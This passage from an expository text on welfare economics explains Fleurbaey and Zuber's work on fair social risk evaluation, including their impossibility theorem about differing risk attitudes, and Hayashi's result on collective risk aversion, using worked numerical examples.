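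A utilitarian can add that penalising inequality in utility makes sense only if the utilities measure something whose distribution matters. If they mainly reflect people's attitudes to gambling, it is much less clear why society should overrule everyone to make utilities equal.

### People who differ in caution

*Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) extends the equal equivalent to societies that don't measure well-being by vNM utility. Suppose society judges a division of money by how much the poorer person has. A fair coin decides whether Ann gets 64 pounds and Bob 100, or Ann gets 36 and Bob 16. Society replaces the first outcome with 64 pounds each and the second with 16 pounds each. If both people have square-root utility, this equalised lottery gives each an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, the same as a certain 36 pounds. Society therefore also judges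 the lottery as good as a certain 36 pounds each, adopting its members' attitude to risk while applying its own aversion to inequality.

When people have different attitudes to risk, society's expected utility is a weighted sum of their vNM utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the sum is evaluated at the equalised outcomes. Fleurbaey and Zuber also consider a society that must follow unanimous preferences between riskless outcomes as well as between equal prospects, and whose ranking of riskless outcomes ignores attitudes to risk. Under mild further assumptions, such a society must judge every outcome by how well off the worst-off person is. Compared with adding utilities, their approach can justify spending more to prevent a future disaster if the disaster would leave people worse off than the present generation, and less if it would leave them better off.

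Values and caution cannot be separated when society has to compare people with different attitudes to risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) prove in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* that no ranking of individual situations satisfies all three of their conditions.

- *Statewise dominance.* If Ann is at least as well off as Bob in every state, her prospect is at least as good as his.
- *Respect for preferences.* A prospect is better for a person if and only if that person's expected utility is higher.
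- *Irrelevance of risk attitudes.* When there is no risk, two people who rank certain outcomes the same way are equally well off with the same outcome.

One of their examples shows the contradiction. Ann has square-root utility for income and Bob is risk neutral. A fair coin gives Ann $10,000 or $40,000, and gives Bob $9,000 or $37,000. Ann has more income than Bob however the coin lands, so by the first and third conditions her prospect is better. But she finds her prospect as good as a guaranteed $22,500, while Bob finds his as good as a guaranteed $23,000, so by the second and third conditions his prospect is better.

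The problem also affects whole societies, even if everyone always shares the same fate, so limiting the Pareto principle to equal risks doesn't remove it. Society has to give up one of the three conditions.

Without statewise dominance, the measure can compare the guaranteed incomes that people find as good as their prospects. It might then rank an education programme that makes people less cautious as an improvement, although its cost leaves them poorer in every state and society would regret it once the state was known. Without respect for preferences, the measure may greatly overestimate how well off a cautious person is when facing a large risk. Without the irrelevance of risk attitudes, it can use vNM utilities even for certain outcomes, but Ann and Bob may then count as unequally well off with the same income. Fleurbaey and Zuber find the last two options more reasonable than the first.

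A similar difficulty arises if we expect a society to become more risk-averse when its members do. *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* (Hayashi 2020) combines this expectation with the ex ante Pareto principle, assuming that society and its members all maximise expected utility. One decision-maker is more risk-averse than another if both rank sure outcomes the same way and, whenever the first would accept a gamble in place of a sure outcome, so would the second.

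Suppose society adds Ann's and Bob's utilities. It can give Ann 10 pounds and Bob nothing, or accept a gamble with a 90% chance of 4 pounds each and a 10% chance of nothing for either.

| | 10 pounds for Ann, for certain | The gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Both risk neutral | 10 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| Both with square-root utility | 3.16 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |

Society refuses the gamble when Ann and Bob are risk neutral but accepts it when both become more cautious. This is because, with square-root utilities, society is averse to inequality in money as well as to risk, and the gamble usually leads to a more equal result.

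Using other weights doesn't help. Hayashi proves that society can meet both requirements only by adopting a single person's preferences, as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same. He sees two ways to avoid this. Society can let people's attitudes to risk affect how it ranks riskless outcomes, or it can stop treating those attitudes as a matter of taste that it must respect. Adding vNM utilities does the first, as when Ann's caution reduced her share of the 100 pounds.
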